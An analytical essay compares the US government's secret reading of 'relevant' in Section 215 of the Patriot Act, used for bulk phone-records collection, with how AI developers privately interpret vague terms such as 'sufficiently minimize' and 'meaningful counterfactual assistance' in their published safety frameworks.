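# Private readings of AI safety commitments and secret readings of surveillance law

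## What are secret legal readings and AI safety commitments?

A secret legal reading is an interpretation of a public law that a government acts on but keeps from the public, usually by classifying it. A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when one of its models has them. In both cases, anyone can read the rule, but a small group inside an institution decides what it requires.

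From 2006, the US government relied on a secret reading of a surveillance law to collect far more phone records than the law appeared to allow. Congress changed the law after a leak exposed the reading in 2013. Since 2023, AI developers have been publishing safety frameworks that contain words such as "significantly" and "sufficiently", and each developer has to decide internally what those words mean. Critics objected to particular features of the surveillance readings, so comparing the two fairly means checking whether the companies' readings share those features.

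### How a public law acquires a hidden meaning

Legislators write statutes in general terms because they cannot foresee every case, so someone later has to decide how the words apply to a particular one. *The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein, 2016) explains that when an appellate court makes that decision, its reading binds later cases and becomes part of the statute's meaning. Ordinarily, people can look up the reading as easily as the statute. A legal reading is secret when the government classifies the ruling or opinion that contains it, while the statute's text stays public. The best-known example involves the word "relevant" in Section 215, the Patriot Act provision on business records. From 2006, the government relied on a classified reading of that word to collect US phone records in bulk.

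Goitein counts a government pronouncement as law if officials treat it as binding and it sets a standard for future conduct. Many confidential documents do not meet this test, including orders to carry out a single action. She counts law as secret whenever the public cannot see it, even if some members of Congress can, because legislators have little incentive to start disputes that their voters will never hear about. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor whose definition the Federation of American Scientists quotes, similarly describes secret law as authorities that "require compliance" but that the government has classified or otherwise withheld.

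Secret operations under a readable law differ from secret readings of the law. Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, which also captures Americans' messages. The government does not announce its targets. But in *Reforming the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's Interpretive Secrecy Problem*, McNeal argues that a patient reader of the statute could work out whom the government may target, where and for what purpose, and that Congress had debated the programme's scope in public. No reader of Section 215 could have worked out the same things. The contrast holds at least for Section 702's main terms, though a court approves the detailed procedures in closed proceedings.

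Two institutions produced most of the readings that caused controversy. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the US Justice Department, advises the president and the executive agencies on what the law allows. According to its *About the Office* page, requests typically concern unusually complex questions or disputes between agencies. *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* defines the office's core function as giving "controlling advice". That control rests largely on custom. Goitein reports that the head of the office told a conference in 2015 that even advice given orally or by email is binding by custom and practice. In *The Force and Effect of the Opinions of the Attorney General* (1974), however, the office had found only a limited binding effect on agencies, with informal means of enforcement. Goitein found that the office issued at least 135 classified opinions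 between 1998 and 2013, about one in five of the total. Among the best known are those of John Yoo, an OLC lawyer who concluded after the attacks of September 2001 that the surveillance statute did not bind the president in certain warrantless programmes. Lawyers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which ran the programmes, were not allowed to read his opinions. The office's reason for not publishing everything, quoted in a federal court ruling on FindLaw, is that officials who expected publication would hesitate to ask for advice early, and the rule of law would suffer.

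The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) is a federal court that Congress created in 1978 to review government applications for foreign intelligence surveillance, mainly surveillance inside the United States or directed at Americans. The Chief Justice designates its eleven judges, who also sit on ordinary district courts. The intelligence agencies' public page on the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* explains that the government is the only party present in almost all proceedings because the alternative would be to notify the target. The government can appeal a loss to a three-judge review court, which did not need to meet until 2002, according to the Federal Judicial Center. For most of its early years, the FISC ruled on individual applications, much as a magistrate rules on a search warrant. According to Goitein, this changed in 2004, when the Bush administration began asking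 the court to approve whole programmes. From then on, the court's decisions set the legal terms for surveillance that reached tens of millions of people, but it published almost none of those decisions until 2013.

An interpreting authority is a person or body whose reading of a rule an organisation treats as settled. The OLC and the FISC are both examples. An AI company needs one too, whether or not anyone there has that title.

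### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ a good deal, but a typical one has thresholds, tests, safeguards and a procedure for making decisions.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what those novices could have done with the tools available in 2021. In version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic set a similar threshold at the point where a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use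 biological or chemical weapons. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

Evaluations test how close a model has come to a capability threshold. Some are question sets written by experts. Others are uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. A test can understate what a model can do if the testers don't try hard enough, and seven of the frameworks commit the developer to drawing out the model's full abilities.

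A safeguard requirement specifies the protections that must be in place once a model reaches a threshold. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get the model to do. OpenAI's rules bar it from deploying a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, safeguards must also meet this standard during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Nine frameworks state conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

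The decision procedure specifies who evaluates the test results and who approves the next step. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's accounts of how severe harm could occur, which are the basis for the thresholds. All twelve frameworks include some provision for accountability and for updating the text. A company usually publishes its conclusions about a particular model in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests, risk determinations and safeguards.

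Companies sometimes choose loose wording on purpose. Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. xAI and the coding-model company Magic rely more on numerical benchmark scores, which leave less to interpret but can miss dangers that the benchmarks do not measure.

### From promise to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR had three of these documents to study when it first compared them in August 2024, and twelve by December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, still described most risk management initiatives as voluntary,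 with a few jurisdictions starting to write some practices into law.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The European Union covers many of the same companies through a code of practice under its AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

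In 2023, a company that stretched a voluntary promise risked embarrassment. Under SB 53, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks state law. Whoever decides what "sufficiently minimize" means therefore also decides what the law requires of the company, at least until a court or regulator disagrees. The developer still writes the text, however, whereas Congress wrote the surveillance laws, which the agencies could interpret but not rewrite.

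### Four acts that look alike

Disputes about broken promises often treat quite different things as the same. Suppose a company has published this rule: "Outside experts will test every major model before release." It might then do any of the following.

| Act | Invented example | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the text openly | The company deletes the word "outside" and posts the new version with a date. | The new rule |
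| Publishing an interpretation | The company posts a note that "major" means trained with ten times the computing power of the last model. | The old rule and its meaning |
| Acting on an unpublished interpretation | The company puts that definition in an internal memo and releases three models without outside tests. | The old rule, and perhaps the missing tests |
| Breaking the rule | Managers agree that a model is major and release it without outside tests to meet a deadline. | The old rule, and perhaps the missing tests |

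An open amendment may be bad and a published interpretation may be strained, but critics can read them and say so. An unpublished interpretation is hard to tell from a plain breach, because in both cases outsiders see a release with no external tests and a promise still on the company's website. To tell them apart, somebody would have to see the memo and check its date. If the company wrote it before the release and has applied it to every model since, it is an interpretation, however poor. If a lawyer wrote it afterwards to excuse a decision already made, it is closer to a breach. Goitein doubts that governments often commit plain breaches. She thinks an official programme that contradicts published law will almost always have a secret legal opinion behind it.

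One government case fits none of the rows neatly. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse read out part of an OLC opinion on executive orders, the published directives by which presidents instruct the executive branch. According to the opinion, a president who departs from such an order does not violate it; he has "modified or waived" it, and he need not tell anyone. On that theory, a president can secretly amend an order while its published text stays the same. Goitein calls the practice one of the most pernicious forms of secret law because the published order actively misleads its readers. She could not establish how often presidents have used it, but the opinion shows that an institution can describe an apparent breach as a change of rule and not disclose the change.

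### Interpretation and determination

An interpretation is a reading of what a clause means. A determination is a developer's finding that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is "the model significantly helps novices make a dangerous toxin", and the developer runs a trial on a harmless stand-in for the task. Ten percent of volunteers succeed with an internet connection alone, and 18% succeed when they also have the model. More testing can help answer questions about the model, such as whether the trial was large enough, whether the volunteers were typical, and whether the model could have done more with better prompting. But testing can't establish whether a rise from 10% to 18% is "significant", because that depends on what the clause means.

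The company needs both answers before it can act, but it may publish only the result. If a system card includes the sentence "the model did not reach the threshold", the reader cannot tell whether the model did badly in the trial or the company set the threshold high.

Goitein reports a similar distinction in Rudesill's work, between "secret law" and "secret fact", and adds two reasons to worry more about secret law. A secret operation may be over in days, but a secret interpretation tends to stay in force because officials are reluctant to overturn it, and it governs every later case of the same kind. Both reasons also apply to AI safety commitments. A determination concerns one model, which the developer will replace, often within months. A decision that "significantly" means a doubling of the success rate will apply to every later model until somebody revisits it.

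Goitein concedes that lawyers often mix legal analysis and operational detail so closely that redacting the detail leaves nothing readable. She answers that they could write differently if they knew they had to publish. A safety team may similarly mix its reading of the clause with its view of the model, reaching both in one meeting and recording them in one paragraph.

### The question

McNeal accepts that there are good arguments for keeping surveillance cases secret but still objects to what happened under Section 215. Confidentiality alone therefore does not settle whether developers' internal readings share the features that made the surveillance readings objectionable.

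He and Goitein object that officials treated the reading as authoritative, so it worked as law, and that it gave the government a power people could not have found in the text. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog that McNeal quotes, called it a reading that "could not possibly be guessed by reading the statutory language alone". They also object that the judge who accepted it had heard only from the government, and that nobody was in a position to appeal. Because the reading was secret, most members of Congress did not know of it when they voted to renew the statute, so they had no chance to correct it.

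Each part can be turned into questions for a company. Does anyone inside treat the reading as settled and apply it from one model to the next? Would an informed outsider have guessed the reading from the published framework? Did anyone without a stake in the release argue against it, and could anyone overrule the result? Did regulators, customers or legislators rely on the published words while the company was using a different reading of them?

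People outside an AI company have no duties under its safety framework, but they would bear much of the harm if the company read a safeguard requirement too loosely. This is a reason to doubt the objection that the public has no claim to know how a company reads a framework that binds only the company. Defenders of secret law have made a parallel argument, that only officials need to know a rule that places duties only on officials. Goitein replies that a surveillance rule places no duties on private citizens but still determines how much privacy they have.

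## How did "relevant" come to cover nearly all US phone records?

Section 215 let the FBI ask the FISC to order a business to hand over records for a national security investigation. From May 2006, the government used such orders to make certain US phone companies send the NSA a daily copy of nearly all the call records they created. These records, a kind of metadata, showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not the customers' names or anything they said.

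The legal dispute was mainly about a requirement that the records be "relevant" to an investigation. Congress had added the requirement only two months before the government relied on it.

### What the statute required

According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), Congress created the power in 1998 only for records from common carriers, lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The FBI had to offer "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. In 2001, Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed both limits. The FBI could now demand "any tangible things" from anyone, and had only to specify that they were for an authorised investigation.

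The provision was due to expire, and in 2005 and 2006 Congress argued over how to renew it. The version President Bush signed in March 2006 required the government to give the court facts showing "reasonable grounds to believe" that the items were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". A threat assessment is a preliminary inquiry that FBI agents can open without specific facts suggesting a crime or a threat. Congress also limited the orders to things a court could obtain through a grand jury subpoena or a similar demand.

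Congress did not define "relevant", but it listed some records that the court should presume relevant, such as those about a suspected foreign agent under investigation or about someone in contact with that suspect. The list did not include ordinary customers' phone records, and the government did not rely on it.

On paper, the 2006 amendment made the power harder to use. But while Congress was debating it, executive branch lawyers were planning to use Section 215 for a programme that the NSA had run since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. They were doing this because the *New York Times* had revealed a related programme of warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, and phone companies were growing nervous about supplying records without a court order. The public debate in Congress on the renewal did not mention the plan.

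### The earlier ruling on internet records

The government already had a favourable precedent. In 2004 the FISC had approved the bulk collection of internet metadata, including from email, under a separate provision that also used the word "relevant". That provision covered devices that record the numbers or addresses a line contacts. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, government lawyers applying for the phone records in 2006 called the 2004 decision "ground breaking and innovative" and argued that the same reasoning applied to phone calls. They also asked the court to defer to the executive branch's judgment of which information might matter to national security.

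The Board pointed out differences that the lawyers had not discussed. The NSA's internet programme took records only from channels relatively likely to carry messages of counterterrorism interest, while its phone programme took nearly all records from the companies concerned. Congress had also designed the older provision for capturing information as people communicated, whereas Section 215 did not clearly permit the NSA to collect records that did not exist yet.

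An opposing lawyer could have used these differences to argue that the 2004 ruling did not apply. But the ruling was classified and no opposing lawyer took part, so a secret reading of one statute was used to support a secret reading of another.

### From some records to all of them

The lawyers' 2006 memorandum contained the core of the argument. The Obama administration published a fuller version two months after the leak, in the U.S. Government's white paper *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013).

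The argument begins with how courts had already interpreted "relevant." In civil lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that relevant material in discovery includes anything that could reasonably lead to other material bearing on the case. Courts give similar latitude to grand juries, the panels of citizens that investigate possible crimes, and uphold their demands unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the category of material will yield relevant information. Some of these demands had covered the records of many innocent people. In one fraud investigation, a doctor had to produce 15,000 patient files.

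The lawyers next argued that the companies' files must contain traces of terrorists' calls, because terrorists use phones, including inside the United States. In 2006 the lawyers admitted that a "substantial portion" of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists, but they wrote of the terrorists' calls that "we do know that they are there".

An NSA analyst would start with a "seed", a phone number that the agency had linked to a terrorist group. The analyst could retrieve every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. The NSA called each round a "hop". Suppose each number had been in contact with 40 new ones. A single seed would lead to 40 numbers at the first hop, 1,600 at the second and 64,000 at the third. Analysts could not follow such a chain across several phone companies unless someone had already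 combined the companies' records. If the government waited to collect records until it had identified a seed, some of the older ones might no longer exist.

The lawyers concluded that "all of the metadata collected is thus relevant", because the tool could not succeed without bulk collection.

This last step is the weak one because it changes what makes a record relevant. In the doctor's case, investigators wanted the patient files because any of them might contain evidence of his fraud. Most phone records would never be evidence of anything, but the U.S. government considered them relevant because its search technique required a complete set. It defended this theory publicly in 2013, arguing that "relevant to an authorized investigation" covered information relevant to an investigation's methods as well as its subject. It also conceded that none of the cases it cited involved collection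 on this scale.

### Seven years of orders without an explanation

Judge Malcolm Howard of the FISC approved the application on 24 May 2006, the day after the date on the government's memorandum. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, his ten-page order recited the findings the statute required and stated that the application satisfied them, but he wrote no opinion explaining why. Most of the order set rules for handling the data. Analysts could search the records only with a phone number for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a terrorist connection, and the NSA had to destroy records after five years.

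Howard did not address several problems. The statute provided for the FBI to receive the records, but his order sent them to the NSA. The order also required companies to supply new records every day, although the government had identified nothing in its memorandum from Section 215 that allowed this. Another law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order was not one of them. The government did not raise that conflict with the court until late 2008, and the court addressed it in a supplemental opinion that December.

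FISC judges renewed the programme about every 90 days. By August 2013 there had been 34 renewals, and fourteen judges had signed orders. None had published an explanation of why bulk collection met the relevance requirement, and according to the Board none had written one. They were under little pressure to do so, because the government was the only party and it was winning. Phone companies had a legal right to challenge the orders, but none had done so.

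On 5 June 2013, the *Guardian* published an order to the phone company Verizon that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The programme came up for renewal six weeks later. Judge Claire Eagan approved the renewal and then explained her decision in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), the first opinion to set out the court's reasons for authorising the bulk collection of phone records. She asked the court to publish it "because of the public interest in this matter".

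Eagan largely accepted the government's argument. Congress had not defined "relevant", so she gave the word its ordinary meaning and concluded that the records needed only to have "some bearing" on the investigations. She reasoned that terrorist communications were somewhere in the data and the NSA could find them only after collecting all of it, so the whole set was relevant "out of necessity". She quoted the 2006 memorandum and earlier secret rulings on bulk collection, including one in which the court had found "the entire mass of collected metadata" relevant. She did not discuss whether the NSA could receive records under a provision written for the FBI.

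### The best case for the government's reading

Eagan's strongest textual argument was a comparison with the Stored Communications Act, which police use to obtain similar records in criminal cases. One provision of that act requires investigators to offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are "relevant and material". Section 215 required only relevance. Congress had removed a requirement for specific facts from the surveillance law in 2001 and had not put it back in 2006, so a judge who insisted on a link to a particular suspect would be restoring a condition Congress had dropped.

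The legislative record partly supports this argument. In 2006 several senators complained that the final bill did not require the records to be connected to a suspected terrorist or foreign agent. Senator Russ Feingold called relevance "an extremely low bar". The U.S. Government cited these complaints as evidence that Congress knew it was choosing a loose standard. The complaints do show that Congress rejected a narrower test, but a senator could have thought the bar too low for demands about particular people without imagining a database of almost everyone's calls.

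Defenders also argued that the reading had limits. Phone records connect people to one another, so a complete collection can reveal an unknown associate of a known terrorist. The government said it could not usually justify bulk collection of medical or library records, which do not connect people in this way. The court's restrictions on searching were another limit. In 2012 fewer than 300 numbers qualified as seeds for searches, and analysts never saw the vast majority of the records. Eagan wrote that she would not have approved the collection without such rules.

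The NSA complied poorly with those rules in the programme's early years. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that an automated system had been checking incoming phone records against an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, fewer than 2,000 of them had met the suspicion standard. The government explained that the NSA had read the court's restrictions on "archived data" as not covering records still on their way into the archive. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this reading "strains credulity" and would make compliance "merely optional". The agency had adopted its own reading of a secret order, and the court that issued it did not know for more than two years.

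Walton required the NSA to seek court approval for each number it wanted to search, but he let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly told him it was vital to national security. Six months later, he restored the NSA's power to approve searches itself, under more detailed rules. The Board saw no evidence of bad faith by anyone involved.

The approval of fourteen judges is harder to weigh, and less impressive than it would normally be, because all of them heard only from the government and most were renewing an arrangement that a colleague had already approved. Former FISC judges told the Board that they were comfortable hearing one side on individual surveillance requests, but that opposing views would have greatly helped them with new programmes.

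### How the Board and an appeals court answered

The Board, which had access to the classified rulings, concluded in its January 2014 report that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme. Charlie Savage of the *New York Times*, quoted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*, reported that two of the five members dissented from that conclusion. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, each attached a separate statement.

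The majority objected that the relevance argument was circular and had no limit. If a record is relevant whenever the government's search method requires it, a method that searches all records makes all of them relevant. The majority also objected that the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. In its applications, the government named several terrorist organisations and declared the records relevant to the investigations of all of them, which the majority considered little different from declaring them relevant to counterterrorism in general. The majority found separate violations in the daily supply of new records, in the NSA's role and in the conflict with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act.

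The government defended the daily supply of records by arguing that it could have applied for a new order each day to get the previous day's records, and that a 90-day order merely saved paperwork. This is a reasonable defense of the daily supply, but it doesn't show that the records were relevant, because each daily application would have needed the same argument for relevance.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also examined whether the collection worked, and could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The NSA did get some leads from it, but the Board judged that they largely duplicated what the FBI could find by its own means. The programme's effectiveness also mattered legally, because the FISC had said in 2010 that its finding of relevance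 depended crucially on bulk collection being necessary for tools "likely to generate useful investigative leads".

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued within days of the leak, and a trial judge ruled against it. On appeal, the Second Circuit, a federal court in New York, unanimously held in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015) that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The judges accepted that Congress had meant to give investigators powers like those of a grand jury. But they found that grand jury demands, however large, had been limited by the facts of the investigation or to a period of time. The same court had once narrowed a subpoena for the contents of three filing cabinets because it was too broad. The phone orders covered every customer and extended indefinitely into the future.

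The judges also noted that the statute required records to be relevant to an "authorized investigation", and the government had not identified one to which the whole collection related. In effect, the court said, the government was treating all counterterrorism work as a single enormous investigation. Congress had also barred the use of Section 215 for threat assessments, in which agents must at least have a reason to inquire. The NSA was gathering records before anyone had a reason to inquire into most of the people in them, so it made little sense to think that Congress had permitted this larger intrusion while forbidding the smaller one.

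The Second Circuit found that the government's theory would apply equally well to financial records, medical records, email and social media. The government's distinction between phone records and medical records has some merit, because a medical file doesn't link two people. But bank transfers and emails do, so even with the government's limit, "relevant" would have covered most records that show who deals with whom. The judges said they would expect Congress to debate such a change at length and enact it in unmistakable language.

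They acknowledged in a footnote that they may have disagreed with the FISC partly because they had heard arguments from both sides.

### Who knew, and whether Congress agreed

When Congress renews a law without changing it, courts presume that it knew how judges and agencies had interpreted the law and accepted their interpretation. Lawyers call this ratification. As a fallback, the government argued that Congress had ratified the FISC's reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, even if that reading had been doubtful at first.

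Whether this works depends on who knew about the reading at the time. The accounts of the U.S. Government and the Second Circuit together show that this knowledge was unevenly spread.

| Group | What they could learn before the leak |
|---|---|
| FISC judges | The programme's design and the government's legal arguments, from 2006 |
| Intelligence and Judiciary Committees | Repeated briefings; significant court filings from early 2007; the original application and order by December 2008 |
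| Other senators | A classified briefing paper, available before the 2010 and 2011 votes |
| Other members of the House | The 2010 paper, but not the 2011 version |
| The public | The statute and some guarded warnings from senators |

Even the members who could see the briefing paper had to read it in a secure room, for a limited time and without their staff. They could not discuss it with their staff afterwards.

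Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, came close to describing the programme in public. In 2010 he called "relevant" an "incredibly broad standard" that could let the government collect information about large numbers of law-abiding Americans, and he urged his colleagues to read the classified paper. In May 2011, just before the next renewal, he and Senator Mark Udall warned the Senate that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act and that Americans would be alarmed to learn of it. The interpretation was classified, so they could not say what it was. An attentive citizen could therefore know that it existed, but not that it covered his own phone records. Congress renewed the law for four more years, by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House.

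Judge Eagan nevertheless accepted the ratification argument. She conceded that classification might ordinarily defeat it, but found that every member of Congress had known or "had the opportunity to know" how the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was applying Section 215. For the 2011 vote, the court relied on letters from the Justice Department telling the two Intelligence Committees that it wanted the briefing paper available to all members. But the case had no opposing party to point out that the House committee never passed the paper on to other representatives that year, or that members first elected in November 2010 had not been in Congress for the earlier version.

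The Second Circuit rejected the argument. Renewing a statute cannot change its plain meaning, and the judges thought the meaning of Section 215 was plain. They also found that Congress could not reasonably have ratified a programme that many of its members did not know about. The court admitted that judges do not normally count how many legislators have read a ruling. But the usual presumption that legislators know about rulings makes sense because rulings are normally public, and anyone who dislikes one can complain to a representative. If members do not know about a public ruling, that is probably because nobody objected to it. People had not objected to the secret reading of Section 215 because they did not know about it.

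The Board's majority took the same view and added that letting Congress ratify a secret reading of the law would weaken voters' ability to hold legislators responsible for their choices. This seems right even for the senators who did read the paper, because their constituents still could not learn what those senators had voted for.

### What Congress changed in 2015

The Second Circuit did not order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating its future. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*, the provision lapsed on 1 June 2015, and President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. After a 180-day transition, the government could no longer collect call records in bulk under Section 215, but it could still obtain particular records through targeted requests based on specific suspicion. The ACLU says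 the FISC let bulk collection restart for the transition at the government's request.

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records by adding conditions alongside "relevant", without defining the word or saying whether the government had been wrong to claim the power. The surveillance law blog emptywheel pointed out that the bill left the word in place, possibly still with the meaning the FISC had given it. The Second Circuit had rejected that meaning, but its ruling did not bind the FISC.

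## Which words in AI safety frameworks leave room for different readings?

The government's case for bulk collection depended on one word that Congress had not defined. Developers' safety frameworks contain many such words. Some set how much danger or protection is enough. Others determine which models a rule covers or what a developer compares those models with. In some clauses, the developer keeps the right to decide.

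### Words of degree

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not define how small the remaining risk must be. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The new text is more detailed, and requires OpenAI to list the ways harm could occur, match safeguards to each, and choose a measure of effectiveness and a passing level for every safeguard. OpenAI may argue, for example, that its monitoring would catch malicious users within "an acceptable time frame" and before they cause "an unacceptable scale of harm". But "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are words of degree, like "sufficiently",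 and OpenAI chooses the passing levels itself. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the standard sets no level of assurance and would fit any dangerous capability equally well.

Developers can make loose terms more precise, as Anthropic does for several terms in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For example, Anthropic explains that a "small number" of world-leading specialists means hundreds, and that AI systems could replace its researchers at "competitive costs" if the costs were within a factor of five. The policy's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons still contains the loose phrase "significantly help".

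Anthropic's most careful explanation is of "double the rate of progress", one sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic defines this in a footnote as one year's progress equalling two years' progress at the normal rate. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would then mean an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), though a reader without the footnote might double nine and expect an 18-fold gain.

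### The same scores on two readings

OpenAI's High biological threshold covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the wording leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to meet the threshold.

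Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 people with some training in biology and sets them a harmless task that resembles making a known pathogen. These results are invented:

| | Tools from 2021 | Tools from 2021 plus the model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 500 |
| Completed the whole task | 1 | 10 |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 2% |

A gap this large would arise by chance in only about one trial in a hundred, so assume that everyone accepts the result.

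On one reading, assistance is meaningful if it greatly increases the number of people who could make a weapon. The model has multiplied that number by ten. Among a million people with similar training, it would rise from 2,000 to 20,000, so the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's account of the danger supports this reading, because the company is worried about a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and one capable group is enough to carry out an attack.

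On another reading, a model enables novices only if a typical novice could succeed with its help. Here 98% still failed, so the model has not crossed the threshold. The wording somewhat supports this reading, because OpenAI wrote "enables them" rather than "enables a few of them".

The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the wording also allows the second. Whether OpenAI must add High-level safeguards before release depends on the choice between them.

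OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores it chooses in advance as signs that a model may have crossed the line. These scores are part of how OpenAI interprets the line, but the framework does not list them. The company's Safety Advisory Group also applies "holistic judgment", so it does not rely on the scores alone.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the earlier framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document repeats the biological threshold almost word for word and adds examples of what a qualifying model can do. Such a model gives information that is comparable to a conversation with an expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to find, and that makes successful troubleshooting possible.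 The examples clarify how good the advice must be but leave open how many novices must succeed.

OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. That is a sensible precaution against uncertainty about a model, but it does not settle what the threshold means. Given a 2% success rate, someone who held the second reading could confidently conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

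### Widening a permission or narrowing a duty

The government could collect only what was "relevant", so it gained power by reading the word broadly. A capability threshold triggers a duty, so a developer gains freedom by reading "meaningful" narrowly, because fewer models then reach the threshold. The developer also gains freedom by reading "sufficiently minimize" loosely, because weaker safeguards then pass. Both kinds of reading leave the interpreter freer to act, although the government's widened a permission and a company's usually narrows a duty.

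Courts had interpreted "relevant" for decades, and judges eventually used those rulings to show that the government had read the word too broadly. "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" has no comparable history of interpretation, so outsiders who learned how a developer read it would have less to compare that reading with.

### Which models and deployments count

A developer can also avoid a duty by deciding that a rule does not cover a particular model. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, which is fairly clear. The framework also covers AI agents, including some that only OpenAI's staff use, if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". It covers changes to how OpenAI deploys an existing model if they are "significant".

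The framework covers smaller updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is awkward to apply because a developer normally learns how capable an update is by testing it, and may not run the tests that would reveal a large improvement if nobody expects one. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

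The wording on internal use leaves more room for different readings. OpenAI's rule for models with High cyber capability requires certain safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" but gives no number for "large-scale". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to externally deployed models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI does not list these cases.

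### Compared with what?

Developers often assess marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model. The wording below for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon comes from the frameworks that Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined in October 2025.

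| Developer | Wording | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "tools available in 2021" | A fixed year |
| Anthropic, for novel weapons | "the best AI models as of 2023" | A fixed year, given as an example |
| Meta | "uniquely enable" | Whatever else would make the same attack possible |
| Microsoft | "currently available open-weights models" | Models that anyone can download now, among other tools |
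| Amazon | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Present alternatives, perhaps including other models |

Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 2% of the time with 2021 tools and 12% of the time with a rival's free model. With a new model, they complete it 14% of the time. That is an increase of 12 percentage points measured against 2021 tools, but only 2 measured against what people can already use.

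A moving baseline may make each model seem to add little while the total danger keeps rising, but a fixed one may require a developer to restrict a model that gives attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no footnote naming a year, so a reader cannot tell from that clause which baseline "significantly help" implies.

### Clauses that leave the choice to the developer

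Some clauses need little interpretation because they impose almost no duty. A company can skip the steps they describe without breaking its rule or stretching the meaning of a word. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators "if we deem" that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinions.

An earlier version of OpenAI's framework promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* alleges that the company ignored that promise, and describes the new wording as "weaker but more honest". Readers can see from "if we deem" that the decision belongs to OpenAI, but they may think "meaningful" commits the company to something definite.

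### When a competitor does less

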